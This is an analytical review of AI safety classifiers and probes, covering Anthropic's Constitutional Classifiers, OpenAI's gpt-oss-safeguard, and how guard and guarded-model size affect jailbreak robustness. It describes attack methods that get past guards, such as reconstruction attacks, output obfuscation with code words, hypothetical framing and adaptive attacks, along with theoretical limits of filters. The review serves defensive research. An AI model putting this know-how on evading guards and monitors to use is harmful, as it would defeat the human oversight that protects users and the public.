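In the internal test, the extra training adds 13.8 percentage points for the 120b model and 11.5 for the 20b model. Going from 20b to 120b adds only 2.7 points after training and 0.4 before it. On the two public benchmarks, the larger safeguard model is no better than the smaller one. The 20b safeguard model slightly outperforms gpt-5-thinking in two of the three tests, which OpenAI finds surprising given the model's small size.

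The two models differ less in computation than their names suggest. Both are mixtures of experts, networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the larger base model has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while the smaller one has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model stores 5.6 times as many parameters but needs about 1.4 times as much computation per token. Comparing them provides little evidence about dense guards, in which parameter count and computation per token grow together.

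OpenAI has observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard with a written policy. This agrees with Anthropic's result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle subjects, risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and cases where label quality matters more than speed.

None of these classification tests measures resistance to jailbreaks specifically. OpenAI's technical report includes a jailbreak test, but it uses the two models as chatbots, which the company advises against. The testers put known jailbreaks around harmful requests and checked whether the model wrote anything unsafe. The 120b version stayed safe in 98.2% to 99.3% of cases, depending on the kind of harm, and the 20b version in 91.6% to 96.3%. The larger model was clearly more robust at refusing harmful requests,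 but the test didn't measure classification.

Another chatbot test more closely resembles an attack that guards face. The system prompt prohibited the model from writing a certain phrase unless a secret condition was met, and the user tried to make the model write it anyway. The 120b version passed 72.8% of the time and the 20b version 51.2%. A message that a guard is checking could likewise contain an instruction to label the message safe, and a smaller guard might be more likely to follow it. OpenAI did not run this test with the models as classifiers.

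## Small classifiers and activation probes in Anthropic's later system

Anthropic's second-generation system uses far less compute than its first and has yielded fewer serious jailbreaks per attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions, the last of which checks every exchange with a linear probe and calls a small language model for only about one in eighteen. The compute savings are large and clear, but the evidence for greater robustness comes from only 21 successful attacks across all four versions.

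### Checking the answer together with its prompt

The first-generation design has separate input and output classifiers, and further testing found two kinds of attack that exploit the separation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless text and has the guarded model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example with code words defined only in the prompt.

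Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues were concerned about the difference between the two attacks, because attackers can probably find disguises that damage the answers less.

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. It then checks the answer in batches of tokens, each time with the whole conversation as context. The software stores its computation on earlier text, so each check processes only the new tokens. Anthropic used its trained input classifier as the exchange classifier, without training it specially for this task.

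However, the classifier that checked answers also became larger. The earlier system combined an input classifier made from Claude 3.5 Haiku with an output classifier made from a smaller internal model. The new system used the Haiku-based classifier to check both inputs and outputs, which raised compute by 50%. The team tested neither a Haiku-sized output classifier nor a smaller exchange classifier, so the effects of context and size are impossible to separate.

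### A cheap classifier in front of a larger one

In a cascade, a first classifier passes only suspicious items to a second one that takes more compute to run. Anthropic used exchange classifiers for both stages. The first was an internal model about a third the size of the second, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

The first stage can use a very low threshold because its false alarms use extra computation but don't block anyone's message. It escalated about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which the team set to flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A small classifier that misses many attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1% may catch nearly all of them at 10%.

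The small classifier still limits the whole system:

catch rate = (share of attacks escalated) × (share of escalated attacks blocked)

If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second blocks 90% of those, the system blocks 85.5% of all attacks. Even a perfect second stage could raise this only to 95%.

The cascade uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic: about 33% for the first stage and 10% for the second. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute. Compared with the single exchange classifier, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4. The updated second-stage classifier would have cut compute by a factor of 3 on its own, because it uses a newer model and more efficient software. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8.

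### The linear probe

Probes began as a diagnostic tool, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Researchers trained linear classifiers on a model's internal states to find out what information those states contain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On real-world data unlike their training data, the probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the same task. The paper recommends using probes as the first stage of a cascade.

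At each token t, every layer of the guarded model produces a vector of activations. Anthropic's probe joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector ψ_t and computes

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

probability of harm = σ(z_t)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts only the weights W and the constant b.

A single token can produce a stray high score, so training uses the average over the last M tokens, with M = 16:

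z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

If fifteen tokens score −3 and one scores 8, the average is −2.3, so the one high score has little effect. During use, the software replaces this window with an exponential moving average so that it has to store only one number.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer may open with harmless sentences. An ordinary loss would penalize low scores on that opening, even though a harmless answer could begin in the same way. Anthropic therefore weights each position by its score:

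w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ)

L = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy used for the first-generation output classifier. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The table gives a worked example for an exchange with three positions.

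| Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.2% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1.8% | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 98.0% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Weighted total | | 0.17 | 2.09 |
| Plain average, for comparison | | 2.09 | 0.76 |

The loss suits a system in which a single flag stops the answer. In a harmful exchange, low scores at the start add little to the loss as long as a later position scores high. If the exchange is harmless, one confident false alarm accounts for nearly all of the loss.

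In Anthropic's tests, smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and combining them lowered it most. The combination also beat the first-generation loss, which gradually shifted to using the highest score so far. Probes that read every layer had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate how little computation the probe adds with Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they describe as having 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. By those figures, a probe would need 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4B classifier.

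Those dimensions are wrong. The model has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, according to a printout from Google in Ji (2025), *Gemma explained*. A configuration file on Hugging Face shows that the older Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, but its vectors have 4,608 numbers. With the correct values, the probe needs about 667,000 operations. The 4B classifier still needs 12,000 times as many, so the argument holds.

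### The four systems under human attack

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

During a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system would therefore use 0.055 units of compute on the scale used above for the cascade, which agrees with Anthropic's reported eightfold reduction. In its announcement, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company puts the added compute at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

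Anthropic also paid people to attack each of the four systems. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal rates in the table are for production traffic. The last column gives exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

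| System | Relative cost | Refusal rate | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
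| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. All four intervals overlap considerably, and no two systems differ significantly at the 5% level in a direct test. The exchange classifier's observed rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from twice theirs to one-nineteenth of theirs.

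The single vulnerability found in the production system is just as inconclusive. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

The evidence is stronger when the three later systems are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the separate classifiers' rate was 2.3 times as high. A difference at least that large would arise by chance 7% to 9% of the time, depending on the test. The later systems are probably more robust than the separate classifiers, but the counts are not enough to rank the three. These figures understate the uncertainty, because one person makes many related attempts.

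The conditions also changed between systems. The guarded model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate classifiers, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and the cascade, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and showed the attackers sample questions with the grading criteria, which probably made the attacks more effective. Attackers also no longer had to spend credits to make an attempt, which may have encouraged casual attempts and so lowered the rate per attempt.

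Universal jailbreaks also became rarer. Attackers found four against the separate classifiers that got answers to all eight questions, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. In the paid program, they found none against the cascade or the production system, and they attacked the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools, so finding none in the paid program is weak evidence that none exist.

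Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in its 2025 study to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the new comparison, which had a rate of 0.073%. The production system refuses more traffic than the exchange classifier or the cascade, which may explain part of its lower vulnerability rate.

### The probe compared with small language models

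Anthropic also compared different kinds of classifiers on the same test set of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. Each classifier's threshold gave a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, the collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through fewer attacks than the external classifier one-third the size of Haiku 4.5, and almost as few as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The two external classifiers had the same task and the same limit on false positives, so their results are another case of a larger guard doing better than a smaller one. Anthropic shows the attack success rates only as a graph, as it did for the experiment with five sizes.

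Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked best, and far better than using either alone. Averaging the scores of the two external classifiers helped much less, apparently because they tend to fail on the same attacks. Anthropic found that the two external classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier did.

For example, suppose the threshold for blocking is 0 and the Haiku 4.5 classifier gives an attack a score of −1. If the probe gives it 3, the average is 1 and the system blocks the attack. If a second classifier replaced the probe and also gave it −1, the average would be −1 and the attack would get through.

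The team chose each pair's mixing weight using the same attacks it used for testing, which favors the pairs over the single classifiers. The bias is probably small for the best pair, because equal weights did nearly as well.

The production system gets only part of this benefit, because if the probe gives an attack a very low score, the Haiku 4.5 classifier never receives it and can't correct the mistake. The savings are also smaller than in the static test, where a cascade of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier outperformed the classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost. In production, escalating 5.5% of traffic reduces the cost of running the classifier by a factor of about 18.

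The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although all of them refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A service with many scientists among its users would therefore have a false alarm rate above 0.1%.

Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The experiments don't test this claim directly, because the static attacks did not target this probe and the human attackers faced the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together. The linear probe that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-3 missed most attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so not all probes are robust.

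For Anthropic's 2025 forerunner to this system, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only one layer. They similarly advised testing the method with adaptive attacks before trusting its results on fixed tests.

### Probes on models of different sizes

A probe depends on the activations of the model it reads, so that model's size may matter more than the probe's own. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 base models from five open families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and one million labeled examples for each model. One of their two probe designs follows Anthropic's and reads every layer at every token, while the other reads a single layer at the last token.

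They built six datasets of paired examples that differ only in the words that determine the label, so alarming vocabulary alone is little help in predicting it. In the jailbreak set, each pair places a harmful request and a nearly identical harmless one inside the same wrapper. The 261 wrappers include role-play templates and encodings.

The error is 1 − AUROC, the chance that a random harmful example scores below a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. In all 30 combinations of task and model family, the error fell as models grew, with both probe designs. With plenty of labels, it followed

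E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For Anthropic's design on the jailbreak task, the Qwen2.5 family gave A = 0.172 and α = 0.207, so each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.87. The table shows this and three other tasks. The errors come from the fitted formula, and the label counts from the measurements.

| Task, on Qwen2.5 | Effect of doubling the model | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B | Labels for an error of 0.15, at 3B | Labels for an error of 0.15, at 72B |
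|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | × 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 350 | 36 |
| Prompt injection | × 0.88 | 0.106 | 0.041 | 1,500 | 79 |
| Policy violation | × 0.89 | 0.145 | 0.064 | 17,000 | 2,800 |
| Jailbreak | × 0.87 | 0.199 | 0.071 | 23,000 | 1,400 |

The general-harm and jailbreak sets contain largely the same requests, stated plainly in the first and wrapped in a jailbreak in the second. The error on the wrapped requests is nearly three times the error on the plain ones at 0.5B, and about eight times at 72B. A larger model helps a probe recognize plain harmful requests much more than wrapped ones. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the jailbreak examples also include a refusal from the assistant.

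Probes on larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D × √N)

where B is a constant for each task and family, 2,135 for jailbreaks on Qwen2.5. The probe gets halfway from guessing to its lowest error with B / √N labels, or about 3,050 at 0.5B and 250 at 72B.

Neighboring sizes do not always follow the trend. To reach an error of 0.15 on jailbreaks, the 7B model needed 61,000 labels and the 3B model only 23,000. On a task about true and false statements, estimates of α from two adjacent Qwen2.5 sizes ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimates stabilized only when the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. A developer who compares probes on two models of similar size could therefore conclude that size has no effect.

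The main experiments used base models, but deployed probes run on models further trained as assistants. On the true-and-false task, probes on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5 had errors 13% to 40% lower than probes on the base versions, and the error fell with model size at a similar rate. The formulas fitted the share of harmful examples missed at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% about as well as the overall error.

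All the tests were static. In the prompt-injection set, Wu and Wei split training and test data by request, so the same 65 surrounding texts presumably occur in both. The trend for that task was therefore measured on new requests in familiar surrounding texts, and it may not hold for texts that are new to the probe.

Enlarging the probe made almost no difference. When Wu and Wei replaced the last-token probe's linear classifier with a small neural network 256 units wide, its AUROC changed by an average of −0.001 across 13 models. Pretraining the probed model for longer did help. On the true-and-false task, the error for OLMo-3 7B fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model, with the same number of parameters.

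## A larger guard or a larger guarded model

An attack succeeds only if the guard misses it and the guarded model gives the harmful answer, so a developer can improve either one. When the guard costs a small fraction of what the guarded model costs, enlarging the guard is far cheaper. It is less clear which change prevents more attacks for the same money, because the relevant experiments either add a guard to one model or compare models that have no guard. Probes are guards that use the guarded model's activations, so they tend to improve as that model grows.

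### How the two failure rates combine

Suppose the guarded model complies with 30% of attacks and the guard misses 5%. If the two fail independently of each other, then

attack success rate = compliance rate × miss rate = 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5%

Halving the compliance rate to 15% lowers the result to 0.75%, and so does halving the miss rate to 2.5%.

Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's overall compliance rate gives the wrong result if the two tend to fail on the same attacks, or on different ones. The second factor should be the model's compliance rate on the attacks that the guard missed. Out of 1,000 attacks in the example, the model would answer 300 and the guard would miss 50. The table shows how much the result changes with the overlap between these two groups.

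| Attacks that the guard misses | Success rate | After halving the guard's misses | After halving the model's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all attacks | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Only attacks that the model answers | 5% | 2.5% | Up to 5% |
| Only attacks that the model refuses | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, better refusal training could leave the success rate unchanged. If the model learned to refuse 150 attacks that the guard already caught, the same 50 would still succeed. Halving the guard's misses would always help, because the success rate cannot exceed the lower of the two failure rates.

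Either kind of dependence is plausible. A guard and a guarded model built from the same base model may share blind spots. But a prompt disguised heavily enough to get past the guard may also keep the guarded model from giving a useful answer.

An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that defeat both the guard and the guarded model. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested guards smaller than the guarded model. Attack success on one set of harmful requests rose from 0% under fixed attacks to 71% under an adaptive one. Multiplying failure rates measured on the fixed attacks would have given a badly misleading estimate.

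Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the rate to 0.75% lowers that chance only to 53%.

False alarms add up instead of multiplying, since either component can refuse a harmless request. Making both components stricter therefore adds false alarms from each. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the guards blocked another 3.4%, so together they would have stopped about 7%.

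### What the extra compute buys

If running the guarded model costs 1 unit and the guard costs a tenth of that, the total is 1.1. Doubling the guard raises it to 1.2, while doubling the guarded model raises it to 2.1. The difference is smaller when the guard starts out larger. The next table repeats the calculation with costs from Anthropic's systems. Its last row uses the earlier list-price estimate for guards that run on a model as expensive as the guarded one.

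| Guard | Guard's cost | Total | Total with the guard doubled | Total with the guarded model doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with a probe, 2026 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 2.01 |
| Example above | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 2.10 |
| Haiku guards, 2025 | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 2.24 |
| Guards as expensive as the guarded model | 0.89 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 2.89 |

Low cost alone does not make the guard the better purchase. Suppose that failures of both kinds fall with size according to a power law, so that

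attack success rate = k × G^(−β) × M^(−γ)

where G is the guard's cost, M is the guarded model's cost, and β and γ measure how quickly each component improves as it grows. A small extra amount of compute lowers the success rate by a proportion β / G if it goes to the guard and γ / M if it goes to the guarded model. The best division of a fixed budget makes these equal:

G / M = β / γ

If the guard uses a tenth as much compute as the guarded model, the next unit of compute should go to the guard unless γ is more than ten times β. If the two components improved equally quickly, the developer would do best to split compute equally between them.

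Doubling the guarded model uses 1 extra unit, which would be enough to make the guard 11 times as large instead. If each doubling of the guard removed 10% of its remaining misses, the larger guard would miss about 3.5% of attacks instead of 5%. To have the same effect, doubling the guarded model would have to lower its compliance rate from 30% to about 21%.

Nobody has measured β and γ for the same system. A power law also may not hold as models grow. For instance, Qwen3Guard's scores rose much less between 4 and 8 billion parameters than between 0.6 and 4 billion.

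The formula also counts every successful attack as equally harmful, although a larger model may give an attacker better help. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model of a dangerous scientific process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a person with full answers from an unrestricted model gets each step right 95% of the time. That person has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps. If a larger model's answers raised the rate per step to 98%, the chance would be about 36%. The larger model would have to give such answers less than a quarter as often to keep the risk the same. Sharma and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration, and real processes allow people to correct mistakes, but better answers would still make each successful attack more dangerous.

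Developers rarely enlarge a guarded model to make it safer. They choose its size for its usefulness and then decide how much protection it needs, so the practical question is whether a larger model should have a larger guard.

### Anthropic's comparison of components

Anthropic's 2025 study provides the most direct evidence on how much each layer contributes. The table compares attack success on a random 10% of the prompts from the human trial with success on the automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that worked against a model without refusal training, so the success rate against that model was necessarily 100%.

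| Version of the system | Prompts from the human trial | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal training and no guard | About 16% | 100% |
| Refusal training only | About 14% | 86% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% | Not reported |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% | Under 5% |

In both tests, refusal training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The guards stopped most of the rest. On the human prompts, the input classifier let through one in seven of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier let through a quarter of those, so together the two classifiers reduced the success rate 28-fold.

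The first figure in the table looks surprisingly low. A model with no refusal training should answer nearly everything, yet 84% of the prompts failed against it. Sharma and colleagues think participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for. If so, the guards prevented some harm that the table doesn't show, by making attackers ask for something less useful.

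The comparison may also be unfair to refusal training. The participants attacked a model that had it, and the automated test included published jailbreaks, many of which people had developed to defeat it. Attacks selected in this way make refusal training look weaker than it would against ordinary harmful requests. The automated jailbreaks had not been selected in the same way to defeat the final guards.

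Some of the guards' effect came from the strict thresholds in the human trial. A guard that matched the system's 44% refusal rate by blocking messages at random would have lowered the attack success rate from 14% to about 8%. The measured rate was 0.5%, so the guards were clearly recognizing attacks. However, an operator with normal limits on false positives could not have used those thresholds. In the automated test, guards with much lower false-positive rates still greatly reduced the success rate.

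These results show the value of adding a guard to a model that has none, but not the value of a larger guard, because neither test compared guards of different sizes. However, the Haiku guards that matched the original Sonnet guards on replayed prompts were protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A guard can therefore be weaker than the model it protects and still stop most of these attacks, if it is trained well enough.

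### Whether the guard mainly determines robustness

Anthropic's 2026 paper compares separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, but the guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4. In a footnote, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that this probably makes little difference because "classifier robustness is the primary determinant of overall system robustness". They cite the 2025 study as evidence.

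The 2025 results support the claim in one sense, because adding the guards reduced attack success 28-fold, while adding refusal training reduced it by about an eighth. But the experiment used only one guarded model, with and without refusal training, whereas the footnote requires a comparison of two different models behind the same guards.

By the product formula, a guarded model that complies with half as many of the missed attacks halves the success rate against the whole system, even if the guard stops most attacks. The vulnerability rate with the separate classifiers was about twice the rate with the exchange classifier. Claude Opus 4 could have produced that entire difference by complying with half as many of the attacks that got past the guard. It may equally have complied with more of them, in which case the exchange classifier was better than it appeared. Testing both guards on both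 models would show how much of the difference came from the guard.

The guard may also be easier to improve, which is a more practical reason to concentrate on it. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained models to resist attacks that had succeeded against them, but the resistance did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers. A developer can also retrain a guard for a new kind of threat without changing the main model's training.

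### Size and resistance in seven chat models

Enlarging the guarded model might still be worthwhile if larger chat models reliably resisted jailbreaks better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven unguarded open chat models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 250 prompts once, with 50 prompts for each of five kinds of attack. A separate run of the language model Phi-4 judged the answers, and an attack counted as a success if Phi-4 labeled the answer harmful or partly harmful.

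| Model | Parameters | All attacks | Hypothetical framing | Disguised text | All attacks, fully harmful answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 30.8% | 82% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Mistral | 7B | 62.0% | 94% | 72% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 29.2% | 66% | 62% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 17.2% | 18% | 64% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 18.4% | 26% | 60% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 26.0% | 56% | 56% | 2.0% |
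| Phi-4 | 14B | 20.0% | 32% | 62% | 2.8% |

Larger models do not consistently perform better. The two 7B models differ by almost 33 percentage points, and the largest model does slightly worse than both 8B Llamas. Differences in developers' training methods seem to matter more than parameter differences this small.

Niloy and Rahaman's data cover only seven models and cannot establish their conclusion that size does not predict robustness. The rank correlation between size and attack success is −0.64, where −1 would mean that every larger model was more robust. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time. With this few models, it would have to reach about −0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result is compatible with no trend or a fairly strong one.

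The direction of the trend also depends on what counts as a successful attack. If only fully harmful answers count, the correlation calculated from the table changes from −0.64 to about +0.3, so the larger models look slightly less robust. The +0.3 figure is based on only 45 answers, 22 of them from Mistral.

The judge, Phi-4, is another weakness. It was also one of the models under test, it received only the first 500 characters of each answer, and nobody had properly checked its labels against human judgments. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. Niloy and Rahaman therefore describe their main results as provisional.

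The three Llama models allow a slightly cleaner comparison because they have the same developer. The 3B model's compliance rate across the attacks was about 12 to 14 percentage points higher than the 8B models' rates, and nearly all of the difference came from hypothetical framing. On disguised text, all three complied at about the same rate. But the models belong to different releases, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

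This study is small, and others have tested more models. HarmBench, for example, covers 33 models and defenses. Howe and colleagues tested one family of safety-trained models on StrongREJECT and found that attacks succeeded less often at each larger size. Together, the two results suggest that size can help when the training is similar but does not make up for weaker training.

Changing the guarded model's instructions may take less compute than enlarging it. Niloy and Rahaman added a reminder to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. On 20 prompts, successful attacks fell from 10 to 2 for Mistral and from 9 to 1 for Llama 3.1. They scored these answers with a simpler rule that sometimes mistook refusals for successes, and they did not measure how many harmless requests the models began to refuse. Even so, the reminder adds only a few tokens, so it is worth trying before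 doubling the model's size.

### When the guard understands less than the guarded model

The calculations so far hold the guard's miss rate fixed while the guarded model grows. One objection is that this rate would rise, because a stronger model can follow complicated disguises, rare languages and long chains of reasoning that the guard may be unable to follow. The guard could then classify a message as harmless even though it contains a request that is clear to the guarded model. Enlarging only the guarded model would widen this gap in ability and create new ways to attack the system.

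Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem based on such a gap. It concerns filters that check prompts, and it makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the guarded model.
- The filter's developers can query the guarded model during training, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights and architecture in use.
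- The filter must accept ordinary prompts with high probability, and there are many different ordinary prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers.

Under these assumptions, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter works. The guarded model has enough time to uncover the harmful request, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

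The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. Ball and colleagues construct the model specially for the proof and accept that its behavior may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. For an ordinary chatbot, the theorem is a reason not to promise that a small prompt filter will catch everything. It gives no estimate of how many attacks a guard of a particular size would miss.

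Its measure of strength is also computing time, not parameter count. If a guard uses a tenth as much computation per token as the guarded model, it needs 50 units to read a 500-token prompt. The guarded model reads the same prompt and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which takes 10,500 units, or 210 times as much. Doubling the guard's size lowers that ratio to 105, while doubling the guarded model's size raises it to 420. Letting the guard reason before its verdict could lower the ratio much further, but would require considerably more computation.

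Ball and colleagues also question whether the guard should be as powerful as the model it guards. They ask why a developer wouldn't replace the untrusted model with such a guard if one were available and trustworthy, and who would check the guard if it were not trustworthy. This objection is weaker when the guard has a narrower job. A developer can train a classifier to recognize one kind of danger without making it a good assistant, and Anthropic used its first guards, which were as large as the model they protected, for this kind of task.

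The available measurements support a milder version of the capability argument. The Haiku guards raised many false alarms on graduate-level chemistry. Sharma and colleagues attribute these mainly to a limited understanding of the subject, since larger guards generally raised fewer. But the Haiku guards did as well as the Sonnet guards against replayed attacks. Evidently the gap between the two models was too small, or the attacks were too simple, for the weaker guard to fail more often.

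Access to the guarded model's internals is another way to narrow the gap. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards miss important information because they cannot observe what happens inside the model. A probe uses some of that information. The theorem about prompt filters does not cover a detector with full access to the model, so it leaves open whether such a detector would succeed.

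A guard that checks answers has an advantage, because the guarded model has already interpreted the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, and it applies even to filters that run longer than the guarded model. The theorem assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognize from the text. Their example of harm that is hard to judge is a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain customers. A readable recipe for a chemical weapon is much easier to judge, so the theorem is less of a concern for the dangers that Anthropic's guards address.

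Some limits do not depend on the guard's size. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers policies for which no algorithm can always decide whether an output is forbidden. Under such a policy, any guard that never lets a forbidden output through must also block infinitely many permitted ones. These blocked outputs are only possible texts, and need not be useful to anyone. The theorem also does not apply when a developer accepts a small rate of missed attacks.

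### A test that varies both sizes

None of the experiments discussed so far varies the size of both the guard and the guarded model. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) come closest in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They placed several language models behind filters and increased the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful answers fell at first and then leveled off above zero for every model and type of filter.

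That result has little to do with guard model size, because most of the filters relied on keywords and other simple rules. Dutt and colleagues also used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. More queries cannot help a keyword filter detect a harmful answer that uses none of its keywords, but a larger language model might detect it.

A team could test this directly with existing open models, for example by pairing each of the three sizes of Qwen3Guard with each of four sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, which gives 12 systems. If the guards check only prompts, a test with a fixed set of attacks needs seven sets of runs, because each guard scores every attack once and each chat model answers every attack once. The team can then work out which attacks would have succeeded against each of the 12 systems, and whether the guard and the model tend to fail on the same attacks.

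The test would have to meet several conditions:

- Besides equalizing the guards' false-positive rates, the team should report how many harmless requests the whole system refuses, since the chat models refuse some by themselves.
- The chat models should have had the same kind of safety training.
- Graders should judge every answer against one fixed standard of detail. Otherwise, a small model's vague answer and a large model's precise one could count as equal successes.
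- The set of attacks should be large. Distinguishing a success rate of 1.5% from one of 0.75% takes roughly 3,100 attacks per system if each system faces a separate sample, and possibly fewer if all face the same prompts.

An adaptive test would take much more work, because attackers would have to develop new attacks for each system. The team could limit it to four systems by combining the smallest and largest guards with the smallest and largest chat models. Repeating Anthropic's human trial on all four would take almost 19,000 hours, so an automated search would be more realistic.

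The results would give estimates of β and γ and also test the capability argument. If a small guard is adequate for a large chat model, the rate at which the chat model complies with attacks the guard misses should fall or stay the same as the chat model grows. If that rate rises, the larger model is understanding disguised requests that the guard could not, and the developer should enlarge the guard and the chat model together.
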